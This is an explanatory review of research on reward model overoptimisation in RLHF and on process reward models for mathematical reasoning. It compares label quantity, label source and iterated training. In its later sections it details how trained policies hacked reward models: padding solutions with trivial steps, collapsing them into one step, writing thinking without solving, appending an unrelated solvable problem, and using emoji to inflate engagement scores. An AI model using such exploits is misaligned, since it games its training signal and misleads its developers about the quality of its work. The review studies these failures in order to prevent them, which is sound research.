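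The calculation assumes α and β are the same in every round. They could improve if developers pool the data, because later reward models would learn from more comparisons, or get worse, because good responses may be harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. The calculation also assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of 2.5 make 10. Gao and colleagues base this on their finding that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which means its square root grew at a roughly steady rate.

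The formula doesn't limit the number of rounds, although Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when rounds become too short. The number of labels also sets a limit. Splitting 20,000 comparisons over 16 rounds leaves 1,250 new ones for each, and without pooling across rounds, that is fewer than the roughly 2,000 at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to learn.

Taken literally, the formula is very optimistic. Setting its slope to zero shows that k rounds multiply both the distance at the peak and the gold reward there by k, so every round would add as much as the first. In the earlier example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.20, four rounds would move the peak from 55 to about 870 nats and raise its gold reward from 1.5 to 5.9. Later experiments have found diminishing gains instead.

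### A test with equal numbers of comparisons

Bai and colleagues adopted the loop because their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, where there were few comparisons. They used their best policies to collect new comparisons from crowdworkers, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They deployed several snapshots of the policy at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which would have made the new data less varied.

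Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the original data. But the preferred policy had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment with 52-billion-parameter models. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from their base dataset, which mostly contained responses from models without reinforcement learning. They trained a second on the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 each from the base dataset, best-of-n sampling and policies already trained with reinforcement learning. All other settings were identical. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

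This gain came from the source of the comparisons, not from a larger total, although the mixture was also more varied than the base dataset, which may have helped too. The count of 44,000 excludes the comparisons used to train the policies that produced the newer responses, which a developer starting from scratch would also have to collect.

The final reward model, trained on all the data, was less accurate on the newer comparisons. Its accuracy was 74% on responses from the base dataset, 70% on those from best-of-n sampling and 67% on those from the optimised policies. If this is because the newer responses differed less in quality, Gao and colleagues' assumption of constant coefficients is probably too optimistic for later rounds.

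Other projects used the loop without separating the effect of fresher data from the effect of more data. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Touvron and colleagues added their weekly batches for Llama 2 to 1.5 million open-source comparisons, which they kept in the mixture throughout, so the total grew as fresh data arrived. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) put more weight on recent data by continuing to train the existing reward model on samples from the latest policy while replaying a 10% share of historical data. The policy improved, but a gain between rounds could come from the new samples or from further training of the reward model or the policy.

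### Keeping or dropping earlier rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three ways of combining preference data over four rounds of training. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the better answer. A 70-million-parameter proxy reward model was then trained on one of three datasets: the newest 1,000 comparisons, 1,000 sampled from all rounds so far, or all the comparisons so far, which totalled 4,000 by the last round. For this comparison, the policy restarted from its original weights each round.

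In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences with all three datasets. Two of these datasets were no larger than the first round's, so their improvement came from fresh comparisons. Pooling the data raised gold reward further, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. This further gain came from the larger dataset, or possibly from the extra updates, since each proxy was trained for five passes over its data.

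The experiment lacks a fourth option, a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs. Without it, we can't tell whether four fresh batches are better than one old batch of the same total size. The first round's 1,000 comparisons are also below Gao and colleagues' threshold, and a reward model with so little data might benefit from almost any addition. The case for pooling may be weaker when each round supplies 100,000 comparisons.

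Improvement slowed after three rounds with most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four with all of them. This isn't an exact test of Gao and colleagues' formula, because distances don't accumulate across rounds when the policy restarts each time. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, which matches the formula more closely, but this worked worse. These policies overoptimised in the first two rounds and did not recover, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this to the loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged optimisation, which matters because even a better reward model can't reinforce good responses that the policy no longer produces.

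Overoptimisation can also return late in a long-running loop. In *CharacterFlywheel*, this happened with the twelfth version of the chat model, after many months of iteration. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's responses above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. The new version used far more emojis, and in a live test it reduced the depth of users' engagement by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The failure fits the definition of overoptimisation because engagement was the team's target, even though engagement isn't the same as quality.

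### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tracked performance as the number of comparisons grew. Their paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describes training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on up to 200,000 comparisons, each with a different prompt. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the comparisons. They measured performance as the average probability that this same reward model would prefer the trained policy's answer to the original policy's.

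The offline method compares only responses from the starting policy. The periodic method switches to an updated policy after every 25,600 comparisons, then retrains the reward model and the policy from their original weights on all the data so far. Both use the same update rules, so at any number of comparisons they differ mainly in which policies generated the responses. The periodic method did much better because its responses came from more recent policies. Overtraining does not explain the offline method's worse result, because the researchers picked its best checkpoint by win rate on a separate set of prompts.

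Their best-known figure reflects other improvements as well as fresher labels. The strongest method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's result with 200,000. It updates both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, and it also chooses which responses to compare. For each prompt, it samples 16 responses and predicts the outcome of every pair using 100 small networks attached to the reward model. It then requests a label for the pair on which the networks disagree most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the chosen pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", whereas the least informative pair gave the same answer in slightly different words. Even when both responses come from the current policy, a label adds little information if they are nearly the same.

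Fresh labels alone did not make training stable. With earlier online algorithms, performance improved for a while and then fell sharply, even though the comparisons came from the current policy. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that the policy learns from. They also project that a million labels collected with their method would match a billion collected offline, but this projection deserves little weight because it extends a fitted two-parameter curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested.

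The theory gives some support for choosing comparisons actively. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as Zhu and colleagues did. If the algorithm requests labels where it is most uncertain, the guaranteed limit on its loss no longer depends on how well an existing dataset covers the best policy's responses. Sampling from the latest policy alone would not secure this guarantee.

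### Freshness without a new reward model

Some of the advantage of training on the policy's own outputs (on-policy data) has nothing to do with reward models. *CroCo* (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to keep up to date. When the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM learned from comparisons of its own responses, it won in 10 of 14 settings. When the responses came from another model, aya-3B, and everything else stayed fixed, gains over the baseline were at most 1.7 points and often zero. The researchers conclude that the source of the responses matters and not their quality, although the two are hard to separate when the other model is only a third of the size.

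*CharacterFlywheel* found a similar advantage for fresh prompts. It compared two reinforcement learning runs from the same checkpoint, one using prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other using prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The recent prompts led to 10.6% greater depth of engagement. These prompts had no preference labels, so the gain came from better data for training the policy. In a full loop, the prompts, responses and reward model are all updated together, so an overall improvement can't be credited to the reward model alone.

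Ackermann and colleagues tried to gain some of the benefit of fresh comparisons without collecting any. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but give more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The weight for a comparison of responses A and B is

(π(A)/π₀(A)) × (π(B)/π₀(B)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary training and 73.6% of the time when the researchers retrained the reward model twice along the way. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the results.

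Much of this gain came from another change. After each retraining, the method also measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one, which allowed the policy to move further. In an ablation with one random seed, ordinary training gave 59.6%, moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't require a new reward model. The weighting was also very mild, because the weights were raised to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Part of the remaining gain may come simply from training a second reward model, whose random errors differ from the first one's.

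Reweighting the old data can't add responses that they lack. Those have to come from a policy that has begun to produce them, or from people who search for exploits and add them to the training data.

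## How models that check reasoning generalise as step and answer labels increase

Some reward models, often called verifiers, learn from labels of right and wrong instead of comparisons. If developers know the answer to a mathematics problem, a program can label any number of solutions at almost no cost, and a verifier trained on those labels can check solutions to new problems. Labels for individual steps cost much more. Researchers usually test a verifier with best-of-n sampling, in which the verifier picks one of n solutions and a program checks that solution's final answer.

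### What more answer labels bring

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained outcome reward models on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a grade-school maths dataset. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 policy on these problems, sampled 100 solutions to each and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was correct, which gives up to 750,000 labels. For each test problem, the reward model then chose from 100 solutions the one it scored highest.

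With few training problems, choosing the solution that a verifier scored highest was no better than taking a single answer from a fine-tuned policy. With enough problems it was much better, and verifiers with 175 billion parameters needed fewer problems to show this gain than those with 6 billion. Cobbe and colleagues think that a verifier with little data memorises the right answers before it learns what correct reasoning looks like. Each problem already had 100 labelled solutions, so the verifiers presumably needed more distinct problems. However, the policy learned from the same problems as the verifier, so both probably improved as the set grew.

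Overoptimisation still occurred. The 6-billion-parameter verifier's choices improved as the number of candidates per problem rose to about 400, a divergence of about 5 nats, and got worse beyond that.

### People, judging models and rollouts

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first wrong step. They could see the right answer but no worked solution.

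*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a judging model, a language model that reads the solution in place of a person, to mark every step. The judging model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Labelling steps with rollouts requires only a known final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used rollouts for Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability by random sampling. It tried soft labels, which give the fraction of continuations from a step that reach the known answer, and hard labels, which count the step as correct if at least one does.

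Suppose a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 8 pencils, leaving 40. A solution begins with "4 × 12 = 46", which is wrong. Of 8 continuations, 5 carry on from 46 and answer 38, while 3 redo the multiplication and answer 40. The soft label is 3/8, and the hard label is "correct".

If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance of a positive hard label from N continuations is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

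If 5% of continuations from a wrong step reach the correct answer, the step has a 19% chance of getting a positive label with 4 continuations, 34% with 8 and 96% with 64. If a problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations from a right step succeed, all 8 will fail 43% of the time, giving the step a negative label. More continuations make this second error less likely, but they also give more wrong steps a positive label.

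Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter model were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts per step, and less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as rollouts increased, but verifiers trained on them were no better. The labels were worse when the model writing the continuations had not trained on the questions, which suggests that rollouts are less reliable on new problems.

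### Process and outcome supervision on the same solutions

Lightman and colleagues trained their best process reward model on PRM800K and their best outcome reward model on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as PRM800K. The process reward model still picked correct solutions more often, doing so for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. But the two training sets contained different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of label.

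For a fairer comparison, the large process reward model served as the labeller, and much smaller reward models were trained on identical solutions, from 1 to 200 per problem. Some learned from step labels up to the first mistake, some from the large model's verdict on the whole solution, and some from a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best best-of-500 results at every dataset size. The large model's verdicts worked better than final-answer checks, which also reward solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

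"Equal data" here means equal numbers of solutions. Step and answer labels give the same information about a correct solution, but only step labels locate the mistake in a wrong one. If a wrong solution has ten steps, an answer label leaves ten possible places for the first mistake, and the reward model has to infer its location from many examples. Lightman and colleagues argue that both kinds of label would take a person about the same time, since judging a solution without a known answer means looking for its first mistake. Step labels are therefore a better use of a fixed number of human hours, but answer labels are still far cheaper when a program can check the answer.

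In Lightman and colleagues' curves, a small amount of process supervision matches a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision does better only when there is more of it. This may explain why Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that the two gave similar final results on grade-school problems.

Labels were more useful when the solutions were chosen selectively rather than at random. Lightman and colleagues trained a small process reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. They then selected solutions to label, 80% of which were the wrong-answer solutions that the small model rated most highly, so it had misjudged at least one step in each. Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. The model trained on the largest selected set performed slightly below the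 trend, perhaps because taking 200 of the 1,000 candidates per problem left too little variety. Retraining the small model on new labels was unstable and brought no gain.

Step labels from rollouts also have an advantage over answer labels. With 10,000 training examples, Wang and colleagues' process reward model was about 4 points more accurate than their outcome reward model, and it seemed likely to reach a higher maximum accuracy with more data.

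*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines the two kinds of label. It keeps the amount of step-labelled data fixed and increases the answer-labelled data in each training batch from the same amount to nine times as much. Accuracy in beam search, which extends the partial solutions that the verifier scores highest, rose from about 69% to above 72%. Best-of-n accuracy and the ability to find mistakes hardly changed. The extra answer labels seem to have helped the verifier recognise promising partial solutions without making it better at finding mistakes.

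### Quantity against label source

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on step labels from each source and tested the resulting verifiers on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions by 12 language models. Experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution, and the verifier has to find that step or declare the solution correct. The verifier's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero.

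The table gives F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest, followed by accuracy in best-of-8 selection.

| Source of step labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
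| Judging model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same 860,000 solutions. Replacing rollout labels with a judging model's labels raised the average on the two hardest sets from 19.6 to 37.8 but lowered the GSM8K score by 13 points. The human labels in PRM800K did best overall with less than a third of the samples. That result can't be credited to the labeller alone, because PRM800K also has different solutions, most of them chosen because an earlier reward model had wrongly given them high scores.

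Average F1 rose from 28.9 with the smaller rollout dataset to 40.1 with the larger, which had nearly twice as many samples. But stronger models wrote the solutions and continuations in the larger set, so quantity may not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues had also tried a much bigger collection, with six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems, or at least three million solutions in total. The resulting reward model averaged 40.2, practically the same as with 860,000.

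Filtering the labels helped much more. The researchers kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judging model agreed on where the first mistake was. Training on the remaining solutions, about 40% of the original 860,000, gave much better results than training on all the rollout labels and about the same results as training on all the judge's labels. In a larger trial, the filter reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Soft and hard labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards, presumably because noise had hidden the difference.

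The released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on data from this filter, averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench. The 72-billion-parameter judge used in the filter scored 61.2 on the same benchmark. The rollouts probably helped the smaller model surpass the judge because they use the known answers, which can expose some of the judge's mistakes.

On this evidence, the source of the labels matters more than their number, at least for finding mistakes in hard problems. More labels can still help when they are reliable, as in the curation experiments on ordinary preferences. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for process reward models.

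Best-of-8 ranks the models differently. The model trained on rollout labels from the Qwen data comes first, but the scores span only 1.6 points, and none of the four models beats taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. Best-of-8 checks the final answer, and policies often reach right answers through wrong steps, especially on hard problems. A developer who tested only with best-of-8 would therefore have missed large differences in how well the models find mistakes. On 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the mistake in 1.2%, the one trained on human labels in 28.2%, and the released model in 56.0%.

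*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) varied label quality while keeping the number of training examples at about 63,000. A 32-billion-parameter judging model checked each solution either once, or 16 times with a vote on every step. A process reward model trained on the single checks averaged 63.9 on ProcessBench, and one trained on the votes averaged 67.5. Showing the judge the right answer instead gave 66.4. The researchers say the answer distracted the judge, which then approved flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in those that didn't.

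Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand. Single checks agreed with these labels 76% of the time, and votes over 16 checks agreed 89% of the time. If the checks had made independent errors at the same rate on every step, the votes would have agreed about 98% of the time. Repeated checking therefore seems to remove some random errors but not those that the judge makes consistently.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

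A verifier that is already good at mathematics may need few labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write out a check of each step before giving a verdict. For training data, they used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to check solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 of its written checks in which every verdict matched the human label. Those 1,000 checks used about 8,000 step labels.

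The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, scored up to 8 points higher on the harder parts of ProcessBench than a conventional verifier that started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on all 712,000 labels in the paper's version of PRM800K. The 8,000 labels alone don't explain this result, because the written checks ThinkPRM trained on also carried over reasoning from a larger model. ThinkPRM also uses much more computation for each solution.

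Even so, best-of-n accuracy on MATH problems clearly improved when Khalifa and colleagues increased the number of written checks from 1,000 to 65,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier also did much better when trained on 65,000 checks selected by step labels than on 128,000 selected by whether the overall verdict matched the correctness of the final answer.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, went further and used no correctness labels. They inserted a plus sign after each step before a proposed first mistake and a minus sign after the mistake itself, then measured how probable a language model found those signs. For a first mistake at step j, the score is

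log P(minus after step j) + the sum of log P(plus) over the earlier steps.

They had a language model score several solutions together, so that it could use some as context for others, and trained a reward model to choose the positions with high scores. The reward model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first mistake than the language model was when it scored each solution separately. In best-of-8 selection, the reward model was competitive with models trained on human step labels, although Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that best-of-8 barely distinguishes good verifiers from poor ones.

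### Harder problems

Models trained on labels from rollouts generalise worst to harder problems. From MATH to Omni-MATH in the table above, the model trained on human labels and the one trained on judge labels each keep just over 70% of their F1 score. The model trained on the Qwen rollouts keeps 42%, and the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data keeps 24%. The human labels transferred well even though they all came from MATH problems.

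The rollout-trained model also rejected most of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. It accepted only 41.3% of them, while the model trained on the judge's labels for the same data accepted 97.1%. We would expect this if rollouts often fail from correct steps in hard problems, because the reward model would then learn to treat difficulty as a sign of error. Requiring more than one successful continuation for a positive label would make this worse, and Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell as they raised the threshold.

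Difficulty matters less for the choice between process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues divided their test problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them, and the process reward model outperformed the outcome reward model in every group. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's choices, but not the process reward model's, got slightly worse as the number of candidates grew. Having the verifier reason before giving its verdict helped mainly on harder problems. ThinkPRM, which does this, had its largest advantage over the conventional verifier on the hardest three of the five MATH difficulty levels.

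### Other subjects

Training on more answer labels did not by itself give good transfer to other subjects. Lightman and colleagues tested their large reward models on 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, choosing among 100 solutions to each. (The text of the paper gives 224 questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234.)

| Exam | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Most common answer |
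|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics competitions | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

The outcome reward model trained on about ten times as many solutions, yet on the three school subjects it did worse than taking the most common answer. The process reward model did better in every row. Each school subject has only 45 or 60 questions, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. All of these exams also involve step-by-step calculation.

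Conventional process reward models can also fail outside mathematics. On 86 graduate-level physics questions, the one that Khalifa and colleagues trained on 712,000 labels got much worse when it had 32 solutions to choose from, and ThinkPRM was 8 points ahead, or about seven questions. On 200 programming problems, ThinkPRM led by 4.5 points. Zhang and colleagues' process reward model also did poorly on these problems, despite its large mathematics dataset.

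Adding another kind of problem might help. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) takes its training data from planning problems, for which a program can label every step exactly. The researchers found these labels most effective when mixed with existing datasets, which contain more natural reasoning.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether process supervision in mathematics carries over to medicine, law, language or biology, where mistakes are less clear-cut. Researchers can test part of this with MR-Ben, which covers reasoning errors in mathematics, logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists MR-Ben among the benchmarks for process reward models.

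### Solutions from other policies

A verifier can learn patterns specific to the policy that wrote its training solutions. Wang and colleagues suspected this when training on their rollout labels gave better best-of-n results on MATH than training on PRM800K. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions, while smaller open models wrote the test solutions. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that their dataset was four times as large as PRM800K.

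ProcessBench makes this mismatch look less important, because its solutions come from 12 different models and the verifier trained on PRM800K was still the best at finding mistakes. The mismatch might still affect best-of-n, where the verifier chooses between solutions from one policy.

Verifiers transfer less easily to stronger policies. Wang and colleagues trained their main verifiers on solutions from policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and these verifiers also helped select better solutions from policies with 34 to 70 billion. But a verifier much smaller than the policy did worse than taking the most common answer. With 7-billion-parameter verifiers, accuracy tended to fall as the number of candidates grew, while with 70-billion-parameter verifiers it rose.

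They saw a similar loss after improving a 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning with step rewards. On 500 MATH problems, choosing answers with the verifier scored 2.2 points higher than taking the most common answer before this training, but 1.2 points lower afterwards. On GSM8K, the verifier's lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. They think the original verifier was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. They did not repeat the test with more labels on the old policy's solutions, so it is unclear whether a larger dataset would have restored the lead or whether the verifier needed solutions from the new policy.

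## Whether more step-level data delays reward hacking in reinforcement learning

A verifier that picks among finished solutions can do only limited damage, because the policy has already written them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on a process reward model can exploit errors in the step scores and the rule that combines those scores into a reward. Training the reward model on more labelled steps could plausibly correct the scores, but it can't fix a flawed rule for combining them.

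Very few experiments vary the amount of step-level data. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports the most direct one, which compares process reward models trained on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts. The policy plays ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, with at most 30 actions per task. The policy and the reward model are both Llama models with 3 billion parameters.

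### The AgentPRM loop

Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, repeats four steps:

1. The current policy plays the training games, several times each.
2. A program finds all the rollouts that took the same action in the same state, and labels the action with their average return.
3. The reward model learns to predict these labels.
4. The policy learns to choose actions with high predicted scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

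The game pays a reward only for completing the task. Apart from a discount for delay, the label q̂ is therefore the share of those rollouts that went on to succeed. If q is the reward model's prediction, training minimises the cross-entropy

loss = −[q̂ log q + (1 − q̂) log(1 − q)],

which is smallest when q equals q̂. The penalty in the fourth step starts from the previous policy, not the original one, because the previous policy produced the rollouts.

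Increasing the number of rollouts from 10,000 to 70,000 makes the labels for early actions more reliable and also adds situations that the smaller set lacks. There are 3,257 training games, so this is an increase from about three rollouts per game to about 21. A state includes everything that has happened in the game so far, so rollouts of the same game soon stop sharing states. With three per game, most actions after the opening probably occur in only one rollout, so each label is based on a single success or failure.

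### Ten thousand rollouts against seventy thousand

When the reward model was trained on 10,000 rollouts, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the process reward on validation tasks kept rising. This is clear reward hacking. Choudhury suggests that the policy may have drifted too far from the reward model's training data, or that the reward model may have been trained on too few rollouts. Choudhury intended the comparison to test the second explanation.

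The results don't settle whether more step-level data delays reward hacking. For the 70,000-rollout reward model, the paper plots success rates but not process reward, so we can't see whether the two diverged. It also doesn't give the number of random seeds for either result. The reported success rate for 70,000 rollouts is 73.9% after one round, lower than the 82% the other run reached before declining, but the two figures may come from different rounds or sets of tasks. There is also some doubt about which run is which, because the paper attributes the same series of success rates to 10,000 rollouts per round in one place and to 70,000 in another.

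A second experiment gives indirect support for more data. In another run with 10,000 rollouts, success started at 64%, dropped to 32% and then recovered. Choudhury steadied the training by mixing a second signal into the labels:

new label = (1 − α) × old label + α × advantage under a reference policy.

The advantage is how much an action improves the reference policy's expected return. With α = 0.5, success rose steadily over 700 steps to 82%, compared with 65% for the reference policy. Choudhury credits the stability to the 70,000 reference rollouts behind the second signal, which offset the noise in the original labels. That is plausible, but the extra rollouts came from a different policy and entered through a new term, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their number.

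However, Choudhury trained several reward models on separate parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once hacking began, but all of their scores kept rising. If the policy had been exploiting only errors due to chance in one model's training sample, scores from models trained on other samples should have levelled off. The models evidently shared at least some of the errors that the policy exploited, and more rollouts of the same kind might not remove them.

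### Success over three rounds

The table gives success rates on 134 unfamiliar tasks, for the policy alone and for the policy with the reward model picking the best of 16 candidate actions at each turn. The reward model is the one just used to train the policy, except in the first row, which comes before any round of policy training.

| Rounds completed | Policy alone | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
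| 0 | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The gain in the third round amounts to three tasks. Choudhury attributes the plateau within each round to overoptimisation, which retraining the reward model then relieves. The evidence for this is weak in the first round. After training the policy, the same reward model could still raise success by ten points when used to select among the policy's actions, so its scores were still informative about them. When Choudhury kept that reward model and changed only the situations the policy practised on, taking half of them from an expert's games, success reached 82% instead of 73.9%. The policy seems to have stalled in the first round because it rarely reached useful situations.

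The content of the data also mattered. InversePRM, a variant that learns to tell an expert's actions from the policy's own, reached 82.8% after one round with 10,000 expert demonstrations. This was nearly nine points higher than the figure reported for AgentPRM with 70,000 rollouts.

### When the policy is paid for the sum

AgentPRM trains each action on its own predicted chance of success, so the policy gains nothing directly by taking more actions. Methods for mathematics usually combine the scores of all the steps. The standard method in reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, often with a discount. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this sum is the main cause of hacking with process reward models.

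Their example is a nine-step answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps are preliminary thinking and the rest are the attempted solution. Steps 5, 7, 8 and 9 are wrong, and the reward model correctly gives them negative scores. The last column shows the credit under their alternative, which puts more weight on low scores.

| Step | Score | Credit from summing | Credit with more weight on low scores |
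|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step scores makes the thinking steps more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely, even though every score has the right sign. The policy learns to write thinking steps without solving the problem. Stopping after step 4 would have given a total of 3.61, compared with 2.54 for the whole answer.

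Summing step rewards also accumulates small errors. If a reward model overrates every step by 0.1, a ten-step answer gains one undeserved point and a forty-step answer gains four. More data might halve the error per step, but the policy could cancel the improvement by writing twice as many steps.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules with the same 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With summing, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. With the alternative rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and hacking appeared at step 270. Changing the rule therefore delayed hacking by more than 200 steps with no new labels. Part of the delay may come from scale, since sums are larger than single scores and make the KL penalty relatively weaker.

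### Averages, step counts and appended problems

Averaging removes the direct reward for length but creates other incentives. Rahman and colleagues trained policies against the reward models described in the previous section. One of their rewards combines the share of steps marked correct, k/n, with a verdict y on the whole solution, which is 0 or 1:

reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.

Policies exploited this by splitting simple arithmetic into many trivial steps. The solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270. If three of the original 19 steps were wrong, adding 20 trivial correct ones would raise the share of correct steps from 84% to 92%, but the reward by only 0.03. This gain still matters because the training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by the rewards' standard deviation. When all 16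 get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the share of correct steps, and the division magnifies those differences.

Another reward divides each step's score by the number of steps in the solution, and the policy trained with it learned to put its whole solution into one step. For example, if one entirely correct solution has a single step that scores 1 and another has ten steps that score 0.1 each, the average over all eleven steps is 0.18. Credit depends on how a step compares with this average, so the single step earns positive credit and each of the ten earns negative credit.

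In the most damaging exploit, which involved only the verdict, policies attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated one that they could solve. The reward model approved the appended solution, and accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps with the two reward models that judge each step, but not until about step 400 with one that gave only a final verdict. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit with a format rule that gives no reward unless the response contains exactly one answer and nothing after it. With this rule, the best of their reward models trained a policy that averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on checks of the final answer.

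More training data might have prevented some of these failures. A reward model that had seen appended problems marked as wrong would presumably reject them, but a larger sample of ordinary solutions would contain almost none. Rahman and colleagues also report that their reward model struggled with very long solutions and marked few of the steps as incorrect, which looks like a gap in its training data. For the two rewards that depend on the number of steps, accurate labels don't help, because the trivial steps are correct.

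### What changes when the lowest score counts

Cheng and colleagues' alternative, called PURE, treats an answer as only as good as its worst step. They replace each score rᵢ with

rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (the sum of e^(−rⱼ/T) over all steps j),

and then sum as before. When T is close to zero, the worst step gets nearly all the weight and the total is close to the minimum. The table above uses T = 1 and their experiments use T = 0.1. Every step of the wrong answer then gets negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first mistake.

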